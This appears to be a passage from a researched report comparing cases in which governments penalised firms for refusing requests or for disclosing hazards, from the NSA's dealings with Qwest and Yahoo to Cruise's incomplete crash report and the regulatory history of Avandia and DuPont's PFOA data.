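| Alibaba Cloud, 2021 | Reported a flaw to the software's maintainers before the ministry | No | Six-month suspension from a partnership | Good: the reported reason was late notice |
| US law firms, 2025 | Took clients and hired lawyers the President disliked | Yes | Executive orders against them | Very strong: the orders gave the reasons |

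### Qwest and the lost contract

Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, is often cited as a firm that suffered for refusing an NSA request. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, went to the agency's headquarters on February 27, 2001 to discuss a $100 million project. Court papers released in 2007 show that officials also made a request that Nacchio thought illegal and repeatedly refused, according to the Denver magazine 5280. Censors removed every description of it from the papers. Nacchio's lawyer said the government had wanted customers' phone records without a warrant, CBS News reported. In July 2001, the NSA gave other companies the contract Nacchio had expected.

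Prosecutors answered with a document listing Qwest as one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the consortium that won an NSA computer contract that month. Emptywheel's blog post *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) points out that prosecutors did not dispute in this filing that the NSA had asked for something Qwest considered illegal. Qwest's refusal is therefore easier to believe than its punishment. The NSA could still have retaliated, since Qwest may have received less work than it would have otherwise, but an agency determined to shut the company out had an obvious chance to object to its role as a supplier.

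Nacchio's conviction for insider trading is a separate matter, although people often tell the two stories as one. Judge McConnell (2008), in *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio*, wrote that executives had warned Nacchio that Qwest was meeting its targets through one-off leases of network capacity, and that demand for these was drying up. Nacchio kept telling investors that the company was on course to meet its targets. Between April 26 and May 15, 2001, he sold 1,255,000 shares, and a few months later Qwest cut its revenue forecast by $1 billion. The jury convicted him on 19 counts covering April and May and acquitted him on those covering January to March.

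At trial, Nacchio wanted to use the secret contracts to explain his optimism about Qwest. The judge ruled the issue irrelevant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*. The appeals court agreed, writing that an insider with important information he cannot disclose "must abstain from trading", even if the information is good news (quoted in the blog Wash Park Prophet, 2008). The first panel of judges ordered a new trial over a different witness, but the full court reversed the panel and upheld the conviction, as Judge Holmes later recorded. No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated.

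### Fines for disobeying an order

Yahoo and Lavabit faced more ordinary penalties. Judges set the fines for disobedience in advance, and either firm could stop the fines by complying.

In 2007 Congress let the government order internet companies to help monitor people believed to be abroad, without getting a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused and argued before a secret court that the orders were unconstitutional. It lost in April 2008 and asked to delay complying while it appealed. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have come to more than $26 million in the first four weeks. Yahoo began complying in May and lost its appeal in August. The appeals court published a censored opinion the next year, from which other providers could learn that a company had fought the orders and lost. The opinion did not name Yahoo, and the threatened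 fine became public only in September 2014.

Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013. The FBI wanted data about a single account. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, agents obtained a warrant for the keys that protected all users' traffic. Levison offered to collect the data himself for $3,500, but prosecutors wanted it in real time and did not trust him. He handed over the keys on paper, in type too small to use. A judge fined him $5,000 a day, and two days later he supplied a usable copy and shut the company down. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, largely because Levison had not raised his main arguments in time.

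Levison lost far more by closing Lavabit than he paid in the fine. He chose to close it because he could no longer keep the promise of privacy he had sold. Nothing in the Lavabit record suggests that agents wanted more than the data, so a government can ruin a small firm without wanting to punish it.

Apple was in a much stronger position in February 2016, when a magistrate judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. The gunman and his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter against the order the same day. The Justice Department accused the company of protecting its brand. In a March brief, it cited the Lavabit ruling and suggested that it could demand Apple's source code and signing key instead. The department dropped the case later that month because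 an outside contractor had opened the phone.

Apple contested the order in court, and there was never a final judgment for it to defy. The best evidence of the government's motive came two years later, when the Justice Department's inspector general found that the head of one FBI technical unit was frustrated that the contractor's success had ended the case. Some officials evidently wanted a legal precedent as well as access to the phone. Wanting a precedent is a reason to choose a famous opponent, but it isn't retaliation for the open letter. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott of Apple, but no agency is known to have acted on the idea.

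#### Britain's order on encrypted backups

In January 2025 Britain's Home Office secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted cloud backups accessible to the authorities. The Washington Post revealed the order in February. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain. It did not confirm that an order existed, because the law forbids recipients to disclose one. Apple also appealed to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

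The original order reportedly covered users in other countries, and the American government objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop the order. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users.

Apple avoided building a way into its encryption by withdrawing a feature, which left British customers with less protection than before. Few firms can count on a foreign government to take up their complaint. If smaller companies received similar orders and complied, the secrecy rule would have kept their customers from finding out.

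### Google's exit from Project Maven

Google's case comes closest to Anthropic's, because the company had a Pentagon contract and turned down more of the same work. The contract was for Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

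In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American military officer, said that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, and President Trump repeated the charge on Twitter. Trump met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later that month and said afterwards that Pichai was committed to the American military. In December 2022 the Pentagon made Google one of four companies eligible for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, but the next administration continued the suit, and nobody has produced evidence linking it to Maven.

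The Pentagon therefore could, at least under other leaders, treat a public refusal as the loss of a supplier. But Google's refusal differed from Anthropic's. Google finished the contract and left, so no commander had to worry about tasks its software would not perform, and other contractors took over. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude with limits attached. Google also blamed nobody in government, and its managers were visibly giving way to their own staff. Any of these differences, or the change of personnel at the Pentagon, could explain the milder response to Google.

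### Ant Group and Alibaba Cloud

In October 2020 the Chinese payments and lending company Ant Group was about to hold the largest share sale in history, worth at least $34 billion. Regulators had already approved it. On October 24 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On November 2 regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules for online lending. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing changes in the regulatory environment.

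The regulators had a serious worry that banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying, because Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. Officials had been tightening the rules for such companies before Ma spoke. But they had known how Ant worked when they approved the sale, and the speech was the main thing that had changed since then. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally ordered the suspension after reading about the speech.

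The enforcement that followed looks more like a policy. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its site. It later fined Meituan, a food delivery company, for a similar practice. Ma's speech probably determined when and how publicly officials acted against Ant, but some restriction on its lending was coming anyway. Either way, other firms could see that criticising a regulator just before needing its permission was a bad idea.

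Alibaba Cloud's case is the only one of the nine in which the firm's offence was the way it reported a danger. On November 24, 2021, one of its engineers told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free event-logging program that Apache's volunteers maintain and a vast number of computer systems use. Security researchers usually tell the maintainers first, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Chinese rules in force since September required companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. It was less clear how far the rules applied to a firm that had found a flaw in someone else's product.

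On December 22 Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing cyber threat information because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised how serious the flaw was and promised to improve.

The suspension was mild, and the ministry had a legitimate reason to want early warning of a flaw that left Chinese networks exposed. It punished the company for telling others first, and a firm could avoid the same penalty by reporting to the ministry sooner. The danger is that a state may use the early warning to let its own hackers exploit the flaw before it is repaired. Companies that expect to be punished for telling a software maintainer first have a reason to let the government decide when the maintainer is told.

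### The executive orders against law firms

President Trump's 2025 campaign against large American law firms is the best evidence of how firms respond to a threatened sanction, because dozens of similar businesses faced much the same threat within a few weeks. Trump disliked the law firms' clients and hires. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* reports that Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, while WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers from the investigation into Russian interference in that year's election. Susman Godfrey had represented a voting-machine company in a defamation suit against Fox News.

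The orders suspended the security clearances of the firms' employees and restricted their access to federal buildings and officials. CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms* reported that the orders also required government contractors to disclose whether they used the firms. The disclosure requirement was the most dangerous measure commercially, because it gave every client with a federal contract a reason to hire another firm. Several firms told the courts that the orders would in effect bankrupt them, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*.

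Motive is usually the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove, but in this case the White House had put its motive in writing. *Fealty Oaths*, a study of the trial records, concludes that the orders amounted to a confession of retaliation and argues that their real purpose was to frighten other firms. All four orders were challenged in court, each before a different judge, and all were struck down.

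#### The appeals in 2026

In March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it was dropping its appeals, then changed its mind the next day without explanation. At the May 14 hearing, its lawyer focused on security clearances, which courts have traditionally left to the President. He said judges could not review a decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was that the holder had refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to a summary in Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*.

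Two of the three judges asked whether a president could then deny clearances to a racial group. *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the third, Neomi Rao, doubted that precedent allowed the court to decide the clearance question. Rao later joined the majority against Anthropic. The government could therefore lose on most of the orders and still recover the part about clearances, which would be enough to hurt a firm with clients in defence or intelligence. Six months later, the court had still not ruled. Paul Clement, who had argued for the firms, said on November 19 that he could imagine the case going to the Supreme Court, especially if the judges divided, according to *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026).

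The American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, is separately suing over the whole campaign. On November 16 Judge Amir Ali ordered the White House to produce drafts, memos and emails from February 13 to April 18, 2025, or claim executive privilege over them. He thought the documents might establish "the existence of a policy of intimidation", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Karoline Leavitt's Loose Lips Come Back to Bite Trump*. Plaintiffs in retaliation cases rarely see such drafts. The White House has asked the judge to stop the association from questioning senior officials under oath, according to *Trump Admin Seeks To Block ABA Depos Of WH Officials* (LaRowe, 2026).

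#### Who fought and who settled

Four firms sued, while nine settled and promised free legal work worth $940 million for causes the administration supported. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* observed that most large firms did neither.

Paul Weiss was the only one of the nine firms that had received an order. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that fighting could have driven away enough clients to destroy the firm, although a judge had by then temporarily blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie. Karp had first looked for allies. Each firm would have been safer if all had resisted, but each could also gain business from a rival's trouble. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Can Use Conduct Rule to Push Back on Trump Sanctions* recounts that other firms would not join a united front and that some tried to poach Paul Weiss's lawyers and clients instead.

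Paul Weiss promised $40 million to settle. The eight firms that settled later, none of them under an order, promised a total of $900 million, or more than $110 million each on average. After Paul Weiss gave in, the administration got more from the average firm by threat alone than it had from Paul Weiss with an order. Cadwalader, one of the eight, settled after learning that it might be next.

Whether the firms had to settle is disputed. *Fealty Oaths* argues that they did not. Jenner & Block, which sued, had another year of double-digit growth in revenue and profit, according to an article the firm republished (Jenner & Block, 2026). Lat's *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny* compares the number of lawyers at each firm in March and September 2025. It fell by an average of 4.9% at the nine firms that settled and 2.8% at five that did not. The groups are small and the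 results within them vary a lot. Perkins Coie sued and lost 8% of its lawyers, while Milbank settled and grew by 5%. Lawyers also leave for many reasons, so the figures don't show that settling hurt the firms. They do make it harder to believe that suing would ruin a firm, though Karp had none of these figures when he had to decide in March.

Settling gave firms less protection than their concessions would suggest. A partner at one of the settling firms admitted that "nothing protects me" from another order. Settling also did not commit a firm to complete obedience, since Milbank and Skadden both took cases against the administration within months.

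#### How far the others went quiet

Reuters (2025) searched federal court records for the 50 highest-earning firms and found them representing plaintiffs in about 3% of 865 suits challenging government actions under one administrative law since Trump's return. In his first term, they appeared in almost 9% of 3,400 such suits. The percentages exaggerate the fall in the firms' work because plaintiffs were suing much more often in 2025. They work out at roughly six suits a month in the first term and four in the first half of 2025, a drop of about a third while demand for the firms' help was rising steeply.

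Some firms continued the work in secret. At least three agreed to do research for an advocacy group in Washington only if it kept their names secret, a condition its director had never seen in at least 1,000 such agreements. Another firm stopped putting its name on court filings against the administration but privately helped draft them. Fear also affected firms' work before any order was issued. One firm stopped attending planning calls for a suit against a city police force as soon as Trump won the 2024 election, the client told ProPublica. That firm later became one of the nine that settled.

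The court victories did not undo this. Strom (2026) reported in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* that many large firms were still avoiding free work on immigration a year after the deal. Trump had issued no new orders against law firms since the judges ruled, perhaps because losing deterred him or because he had little left to gain. Winning seems to have mattered more for the firms that sued. WilmerHale later helped win Anthropic's case in California, according to Penton (2026) in *Law360's Legal Lions Of The Week*.

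### The refusals nobody hears about

Like reported lawsuits, these nine famous cases cannot show how often governments retaliate against firms that refuse them. They could overstate the rate, because a firm that refuses in a meeting and hears nothing more about it doesn't make the news. But they could also understate it, because a firm that quietly loses its next contract doesn't make the news either.

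A leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general is a rare account of refusals made out of public view. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency asked seven companies, which the draft identifies only by letter, to help with a new surveillance programme, and told them that taking part was voluntary. Three agreed within days and a fourth gave minimal help. Company E's chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records for the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, but the company's general counsel eventually decided against it. Company F declined to provide the content of emails because it feared being sued. Company G's lawyer wanted an outside opinion, and the NSA dropped its request because it considered telling more people about the programme too risky.

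The pages on these approaches mention no reprisal against E or F, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the agency wrote the report itself. The report also cannot settle Nacchio's claim, because the programme began months after the meeting he complained of. It does show two refusals that the public did not know about for years, and neither led to a known dispute.

The case also shows that firms can ask to be legally compelled instead of refusing or complying voluntarily, which can be the safest outcome for a company afraid of both its customers and its government. In 2003 Company C, worried about its liability, asked the Attorney General for a written opinion that the programme was legal and a direction to comply, and it received both. After the New York Times exposed the surveillance in December 2005, one provider said it would rather hand over call records under a court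 order than on the President's word alone, and the government obtained an order in May 2006.

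## How disclosure led to enforcement in medicine, chemicals, cars and other fields

Firms disclose dangers in routine reports as well as in public disputes. Laws require drug makers, chemical companies, carmakers and hospitals to report certain hazards, and officials use the reports partly to decide whom to investigate. Penalties can follow for the hazard itself, for reporting it late or for concealing it.

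Suppose a carmaker discovers that its brakes sometimes fail. It has to pay if the regulator orders a recall or injured drivers win compensation. It may also be penalized for delay if it had five days to report the fault and took five months, or for concealment if it left the failures out of its reports or told customers that the brakes were sound. Prompt and full reporting protects the carmaker from these penalties, but the carmaker may have to pay for a recall or compensation sooner.

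### Avandia and the trial registry

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) began selling the diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone) in 1999. The evidence against it became public because of a dispute over another drug. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had withheld unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. GSK settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post its trial results online. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the Paxil data and announced a registry, and that it was settling to avoid the cost of litigation. The settlement made the registry an obligation, even if GSK had planned it anyway. The first results came from 65 trials of Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*.

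Three years later, Nissen and Wolski (2007), two researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, used the registry to look for heart problems. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* combined 42 trials, in which 15,560 patients took rosiglitazone and 12,283 did not. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug (an odds ratio of 1.43). The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 1.03 to 1.98, or from almost no increase to nearly double the odds. For deaths from heart disease and strokes, the odds ratio was 1.64, but the interval, from 0.98 to 2.74, included no increase.

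The absolute risk was small. NEJM Journal Watch gave a baseline heart attack rate of 0.6%, which implies two or three extra heart attacks per thousand patients on the drug. But millions of people had diabetes, and a drug meant to protect their health should not have raised one of their main risks.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised patients that same month to talk to their doctors, and Avandia's label later gained prominent warnings about heart failure and heart attacks. GSK had given the agency a similar analysis in 2006, so publicity seems to have sped up the FDA's response. The agency addressed only the suspected hazard and left GSK's other products alone, though a regulator that acts only after press coverage can look vindictive.

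In 2010 Nissen and Wolski updated their analysis with more trials. The odds ratio for heart attacks fell to 1.28, and the apparent increase in deaths largely disappeared. There was still no large trial that could settle the question (Medical Xpress, 2010). That September the FDA restricted Avandia to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines, and European regulators suspended it.

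The FDA then had researchers at Duke University re-examine patient records from RECORD, a GSK trial with more than 4,000 participants. They found no increase in heart attacks or deaths compared with standard diabetes drugs, and in November 2013 the FDA said it would lift most of the restrictions. By then few patients were taking Avandia. Worldwide sales were about $3 billion in 2006 and had roughly halved by 2008.

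GSK had meanwhile agreed, in 2012, to plead guilty to leaving safety data out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007 and to pay a criminal fine of $242.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The missing data included two studies undertaken in response to European regulators' concerns about heart risks. GSK also paid $657 million to settle civil allegations that it had misled doctors about Avandia's safety. About $2.1 billion of the $3 billion total often given in news reports was for other conduct, mostly the promotion and pricing of other drugs.

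The later evidence in Avandia's favour does not make the criminal fine unjust. Regulators need a company's data to find out whether a suspected danger is real, so companies have to report it whether or not the danger proves real. The case still gives drug makers a reason to dislike open registries. GSK's published data helped outsiders raise an alarm that better evidence later weakened, and Avandia never recovered.

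### DuPont's blood and water tests

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the US Environmental Protection Agency immediately when they obtain information reasonably suggesting that a substance poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty continues until the company reports the information or knows that the agency already has it. DuPont allegedly broke this rule for nearly 20 years, according to an agency settlement memorandum (EPA, 2013).

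DuPont began using PFOA, a chemical involved in making Teflon, at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia in 1951. In 1981 it obtained blood tests from pregnant workers and their babies, which gave the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. By 1987 it knew that the drinking water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own safety guideline allowed. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's waste permit, and DuPont left out the blood tests.

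The agency learned of all this in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of local residents and had obtained its internal documents. The agency filed a complaint in 2004. DuPont settled in December 2005, paying a $10.25 million fine and promising $6.25 million for environmental projects. It admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

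The agency called this its largest administrative penalty ever, but the theoretical maximum was much higher. At $25,000 a day, rising to $27,500 in 1997, the fine for withholding the placental data alone could have reached $183.8 million. Officials accepted less because they might have lost on two legal points:

- If a judge had decided that the missing data did not directly disrupt the agency's work, its own penalty policy would have divided the fine by 30, to about $6.1 million.
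- If a judge had counted only the violations from the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been about $16.6 million.

They also risked collecting nothing for the water tests, because a 1990s amnesty for late reports had left it unclear what DuPont still had to disclose. The fine came to a little over $500,000 for each year DuPont had withheld the placental data.

The memorandum also includes a case of simple delay. In the summer of 2004, DuPont received blood results showing high levels of PFOA in 12 people who lived near the plant. Bilott sent the results to the agency on September 15, before DuPont did. The agency counted ten days of violation and calculated a penalty of $42,250.

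A daily fine encourages a company to report new information quickly, but it can discourage a company that has already been silent for a long time from reporting at all. After ten years at $25,000 a day, a company that comes forward risks a fine of about $91 million. If it thinks the agency is unlikely to find out, it may stay silent.

DuPont's later disclosures also led to charges. While negotiating over the first charges, it sent the agency 41 boxes of documents about PFOA. The agency already had most of the information, but it found three rat studies from 1997 that it had not seen, and each became another alleged violation. DuPont's blood test results for ten more residents led to a fourth. These four charges added $250,000 to the fine and $1.25 million to the cost of the projects. That was well below the approximately $4.5 million that the agency's penalty policy suggested for the rat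 studies alone, but officials attributed the reduction to weaknesses in their case rather than to DuPont's cooperation.

The EPA said companies sent it significantly more risk information after it filed the complaint. It gave no figures and was defending the settlement at the time, but the claim is plausible, since other chemical companies had just learned that a plaintiff's lawyer could expose their files. According to the EPA's website, the documents from the case also contributed to later orders protecting drinking water near the plant. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which had taken over the plant, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 lawsuits from people who said PFOA had made them ill.

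### Crash reports for automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The order covers driverless systems as well as driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that the agency uses the reports for investigation and enforcement.

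In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports of crashes in poor visibility involving the company's Full Self-Driving system. In August 2025, it began looking into Tesla's reporting because the company had submitted many crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. Neither investigation suggests that officials resented anything Tesla had said.

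A company can also report a fault and keep operating. In December 2023 two driverless cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. Waymo told the authorities, updated its software and recalled 444 vehicles. It kept its permits and continued to expand.

Companies that collect more data report more crashes. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles send it detailed data may learn of a crash almost immediately, while another may hear of one only if the owner complains. NHTSA's reporting order does not require a company to seek more details after it files a report. The agency also does not collect miles driven under the order, so the public cannot calculate crash rates from the reports. A carmaker that monitors its vehicles closely can therefore look more dangerous than one that does not. This gives it a reason to avoid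 learning about crashes, the same reason a firm has to skip a safety test.

NHTSA has relaxed the order since 2021. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update after ten. The 2025 version allows five days, and it no longer requires reports of some minor crashes or monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explained that the one-day rule had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency's own follow-up often took several days to begin. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. NHTSA estimated that the changes and companies' growing experience had cut the annual reporting burden from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

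#### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported an accident but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

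The next morning Cruise employees described the accident to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video that day, but its written report also left out the dragging, and a second report ten days after the accident did not correct the omission.

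The California Public Utilities Commission waited longer for a full account. In a phone call, a Cruise employee had told one of the commission's analysts only that the car stopped on impact. The commission asked for video on October 5 and received the full version on October 19. On October 24, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called that claim misleading.

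Cruise eventually paid three penalties for its incomplete accounts:

- $112,500 to the utilities regulator, which Claims Journal (2024) reported was the maximum of $7,500 for each of 15 days.
- $1.5 million to NHTSA.
- A criminal fine of $500,000, under an agreement that postponed prosecution for three years and would end it if Cruise kept its promises.

Federal prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation, sharing privileged documents and parting with the employees responsible.

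These penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. The suspension of its permits on October 24 probably cost Cruise much more, since it shut down the driverless service in California. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars.

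*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits because its cars were unsafe and because it had misrepresented safety information. Either finding could have justified action, so the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had given a frank account on October 3. A frank account would at least have spared Cruise the three penalties and given officials more reason to trust its repairs.

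General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024, after more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 (Michigan Public, 2024). Cruise had been losing money for years before the accident, so the false report does not fully explain GM's decision.

### Investigations that start automatically

American hospitals and health insurers must tell the Department of Health and Human Services within 60 days of discovering a breach of health records that affects 500 or more people. The department lists these breaches on a public website, and its Office for Civil Rights investigates all of them as a matter of policy. Smaller breaches go into an annual report and usually attract less attention.

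Automatic investigation protects well against retaliation because officials do not choose which reports to pursue. It is less effective at encouraging hospitals to report, because they know that after a large breach investigators will ask whether they had assessed their risks and protected their computers beforehand. A hospital that finds around 500 affected patients also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. However, most investigations end with advice or corrective steps rather than a payment.

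The health insurer Anthem reported in 2015 that hackers had stolen the records of nearly 79 million people. In 2018 it paid the US Department of Health and Human Services $16 million to settle allegations of weak security. Presence Health, a hospital network in Illinois, lost paper schedules with information about 836 patients and took more than 100 days to notify the department. It paid $475,000 in 2017, in the department's first settlement over late notice. That is about $570 per patient, compared with 20 cents per person in Anthem's case. The department does not set payments per victim, but the Presence settlement shows that a smaller organisation can pay a lot for reporting a minor breach late.

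### Meta's research on young users

No law required Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to publish its internal research on teenagers. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave journalists and regulators thousands of internal documents. According to one slide, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who had already reported body image problems, and that the research also found benefits.

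Internal documents later became evidence in court. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, and in March 2026 a jury found that the company had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and harm to children's mental health. The Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reported a penalty of $375 million, or 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. San Jose Inside's *New Mexico Wins $375M Landmark Verdict Against Meta* describes evidence that employees and outside experts had repeatedly warned the company.

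In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to make changes to its platforms, such as improving age checks and reducing addictive features. The money is for treatment, prevention and similar services, so Meta is paying mainly for the hazard itself, whereas much of the jury's case concerned misleading statements. Meta said it would appeal and that it had been "transparent about the challenges" of removing harmful content. The total of $942 million is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put at about $60 billion.

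In March, a Los Angeles jury also found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and ordered them to pay $6 million in total, according to CBN News' *Social Media Giant Gets Smacked with Massive Fine*.

Executives could conclude from the New Mexico case that they should make their public statements match their research, or that they should do less research so prosecutors have less to find.

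In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former Meta employees had given Congress about the company's research on children in virtual reality. The employees alleged that after Frances Haugen's 2021 leak, company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked sensitive studies, and had suggested ways to keep findings under legal privilege. Two former researchers repeated the main allegations to a Senate committee. Meta said that the employees had used a few examples to create a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division, including studies of young people's safety and well-being.

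Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe an earlier example, a 2020 project called Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta ended the work because it disliked the results. Meta says the study was flawed because participants who already believed Facebook was bad for them might have felt better for that reason alone.

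The number of approved studies is good evidence that Meta did not stop research on young people. It does not disprove the narrower allegation, because lawyers could have approved 180 studies and still kept researchers away from the questions most likely to interest a court. The plaintiffs, however, have a strong incentive to present an ordinary disagreement over methods as suppression. Mercury predates Haugen's leak, so fear of more leaks cannot explain why it ended.

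### Warnings from scientists

Scientists who warn about their own field can lose some freedom to work in it, even if nobody accuses them of hiding anything. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their concerns included bacteria that might acquire new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, though no such accident had occurred. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed on safety rules to replace the pause, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded.

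When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to such work and later extended it. A panel of residents questioned experts for months, and in February 1977 the city allowed the research under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones.

The council was responding to the danger that scientists had described, and it applied the halt to the whole city, whether or not a researcher had signed the letter. But the halt would have been unlikely without the letter. As researchers gained experience, the risk seemed lower than Berg's group had feared, and federal officials relaxed their guidelines from 1978. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it. A warning can therefore discourage later ones even if the authorities respond fairly,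 because the people who gave it may come to feel that they brought needless restrictions on their colleagues.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board recommended that journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and dozens of other researchers announced a 60-day pause in such research, but it lasted a year. The board reversed its recommendation after reading revised versions, and both papers were published in full in 2012.

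The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. The requirement restricted the disclosure itself, unlike the Cambridge halt, which restricted laboratory work. It was not retaliation, because officials were trying to stop dangerous instructions from spreading and acted before publication rather than punishing him for it afterwards. But any scientist with a similar result could see that telling the authorities might delay or block the paper.

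In October 2014 the US government also paused funding for experiments that could make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. Accidents at federal laboratories that summer were the immediate cause, but the earlier argument over the ferret papers had made a pause more likely. The pause lasted until December 2017 and affected some researchers who had no part in the accidents or the ferret papers.

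### Whether concealment cost more than the hazard

Whether the cover-up hurt these companies more than the underlying conduct depends on whether one counts only payments to governments. The table leaves out Cruise's permits because the California DMV suspended them for both the cover-up and the underlying conduct.

| Case | Cost of the hazard | Cost of delay or concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Avandia | About $1.5 billion a year in lost sales by 2008 | $900 million |
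| DuPont and PFOA | $671 million to people who said they were ill | $10.25 million fine, plus $6.25 million for projects |
| Cruise | Reported $8 million to $12 million to the pedestrian | $2.1 million |
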